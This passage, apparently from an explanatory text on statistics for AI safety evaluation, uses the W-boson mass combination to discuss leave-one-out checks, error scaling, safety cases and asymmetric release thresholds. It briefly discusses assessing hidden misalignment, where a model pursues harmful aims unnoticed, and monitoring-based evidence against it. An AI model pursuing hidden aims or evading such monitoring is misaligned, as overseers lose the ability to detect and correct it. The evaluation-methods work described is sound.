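A working group with members from the rival experiments examined the disagreement in *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements* (Amoroso, Andari and colleagues, 2023). The group first adjusted the results to a common theoretical model, so that differences in assumptions would not look like differences in mass. It then used BLUE to combine all the results, and repeated the combination leaving out each experiment in turn. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would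 produce at least as much disagreement.

| Experiment left out | Combined mass (MeV) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80,394.6 ± 11.5 | 0.5% |
| LEP | 80,397.1 ± 12.3 | 0.2% |
| D0 | 80,397.1 ± 11.6 | 1.9% |
| ATLAS | 80,405.0 ± 13.2 | 0.5% |
| LHCb | 80,402.6 ± 12.4 | 0.7% |
| CDF | 80,369.2 ± 13.3 | 91% |

These figures use the model of the proton's interior that made the experiments agree best. CDF differed from the rest by 3.6 to 5.2 standard errors, depending on the model used. Amoroso and colleagues called the full combination disfavoured and asked for further measurements. They did not claim to know what had gone wrong or in which experiment.

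The usual alternative is to keep every result and enlarge the error, as in the scaling method described earlier. When nobody knows which errors are too small, the PDG assumes that all of them are too small by the same factor. If two equally precise values disagree badly, the enlarged error is about half the gap between them, so readers can see that the quantity is not well known. For the W mass, the factor would have been about 1.9 and the result 80,395 ± 22 MeV, a central value close to neither CDF's nor the others'. Amoroso and colleagues rejected this because a single underestimated error common to all the experiments was unlikely.

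The PDG routinely enlarges the error when results disagree, but it may decline to use an average when the disagreement is very large. *Systematic treatment of hypernuclear data and application to the hypertriton* (2022) treats an average as unreliable when the error has to be enlarged by more than a factor of 2. The W combination would have exceeded that limit with some of the other models of the proton, which gave factors of up to 2.7.

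Later measurements supported leaving CDF out. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) reported 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, which is almost as precise as CDF's result and agrees with the theory. *Mass and Width of the W Boson* (Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar, 2026) describes the working group's update of May 2026, which includes this result and a refined one from ATLAS. The probability of at least as much disagreement as observed is now 0.06% with CDF and 96.9% without it. The official world average, 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV, omits CDF. For the W boson's width, the same review keeps three mildly inconsistent measurements and enlarges the error by a factor of 1.7. Leaving out a result seems justified only when the conflict is severe and one measurement clearly causes it.

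CMS also took two precautions that safety testers could copy. The physicists added a secret random offset to the mass until they had fixed their methods, so that they couldn't steer the analysis towards an expected answer. They also tested the method on the Z boson, whose mass is already known very precisely, by treating one of its two decay particles as undetected. The result was consistent with the known mass. A safety tester could similarly test a benchmark or probe on a model trained to answer a known share of requests harmfully.

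Leaving out each instrument in turn is much less conclusive in the running example.

| Instrument left out | Combined estimate (%) | Probability of so much disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 ± 0.4 | 4% |
| Benchmark | 6.4 ± 0.9 | 37% |
| Red team | 4.4 ± 0.4 | 7% |
| Probe | 4.2 ± 0.5 | 5% |

The remaining instruments agree best without the benchmark, which has the largest bias here. But removing the most precise instrument always makes disagreement harder to detect, and the difference between 37% and 7% is weak evidence compared with that between 91% and 1.9%. The table also shows that the model passes the 5% limit only if the benchmark is included. A tester who has no independent reason to trust the benchmark should publish the separate readings and say that the release decision depends on the benchmark. A developer with a release date usually can't wait for another experiment, as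 the physicists could for CMS.

### How developers judge thresholds

Developers mostly reach their most serious judgments without combining evaluation results into one number. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to make a novel one. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also placed the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, at CB-1 but not CB-2.

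An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, finds that most of the case rests on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to show strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. The strength of this negative evidence depends on how often the same exercise would have exposed a model with CB-2 ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks in red-teaming doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly when teams have limited access or resources. No model is publicly known to be at CB-2, so a positive control is hard to find. One option is to have human specialists secretly answer in the model's place and see whether the graders recognise their expertise.

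Safety cases give such judgments more structure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines them as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific purpose and context. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar form. Its assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, contains eight main claims, several with numbered subclaims. One main claim is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Its four subclaims use only "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

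Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they rest on separate evidence. If each halved the odds of hidden misalignment, and they were independent given whether the model is misaligned, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 16. If all four relied on the same monitoring, the factor could be little more than 2. When a developer writes "very unlikely", a reader can't tell from those words which case the developer assumed.

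Putting numbers on a safety case can expose such gaps. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that Barrett and colleagues checked a Google DeepMind argument that a model lacked certain dangerous abilities. They used confirmation theory, which measures how far evidence raises the probability of a claim, and found that the test tasks only weakly supported the stronger claims that, in real use, the model lacked both basic awareness of its situation and stealth at the level of top humans.

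An explicit formula is easier to check than a written argument, and harder to manipulate if the tester fixes it before seeing the results. But it handles a decisive finding badly. Under BLUE, the model in the running example passed even when the red team's success rate doubled to 16%, and a reproduced, working recipe for a weapon would count as just one more success. Evaluators who rely on written judgment can let that one finding decide the matter, but they can also explain it away.

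A developer can get most of both advantages by committing in advance to a formula for the rate and to a list of findings that stop a release whatever rate the formula gives. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes something similar for biology, with warning levels below the main threshold and margins fixed beforehand to leave less room for motivated reasoning once results are in. It also notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both kinds of weapon, although Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had crossed only the lower threshold. That is sensible when the judgment is unclear, because the precautions would do much less harm than a mistake.

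### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

BLUE minimises variance, and most of the comparisons so far used mean squared error. Both criteria treat an estimate that is 2 points too low as just as bad as one that is 2 points too high. In a release decision, the low estimate could put a dangerous model into use, while the high estimate might only delay a safe model.

If releasing an unsafe model costs *L* times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one, release has the lower expected cost only when

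probability that the model is unsafe < 1 / (1 + L).

If a miss and a delay are equally bad, the model passes when the probability that its true rate is above 5% is less than 50%, which is the same as requiring an estimate below 5%. BLUE's estimate is 4.57%, with a standard error of 0.44 points. For a tester who had no prior view of the rate and trusts the standard error, this implies a probability of about 16% that the true rate is above 5%. The model therefore passes only if a miss is less than about five times as bad as a delay. If a miss is ten times as bad, the probability must be below 9%, which requires an estimate of 4.4% or lower. If it is a hundred times as bad, the estimate must be 4.0% or lower.

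Kaur uses the same reasoning to calculate how many prompts a clean benchmark needs. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a delay and the tester starts from even odds, the result must shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 independent prompts when the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Current benchmarks are easily large enough for the first figure but not for the last.

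When one kind of error does more harm than the other, that can also change which estimator a tester should prefer. For example, one estimator might be unbiased with a standard error of 2 points, while another is 1.5 points too low on average but has a standard error of 1 point. Their mean squared errors are 4 and 3.25, so the biased estimator is better by that measure. But if the true rate is 6%, the unbiased estimate falls below the 5% limit 31% of the time and the biased one 69% of the time, so a tester using the biased estimator would approve this unsafe model more than twice as often.
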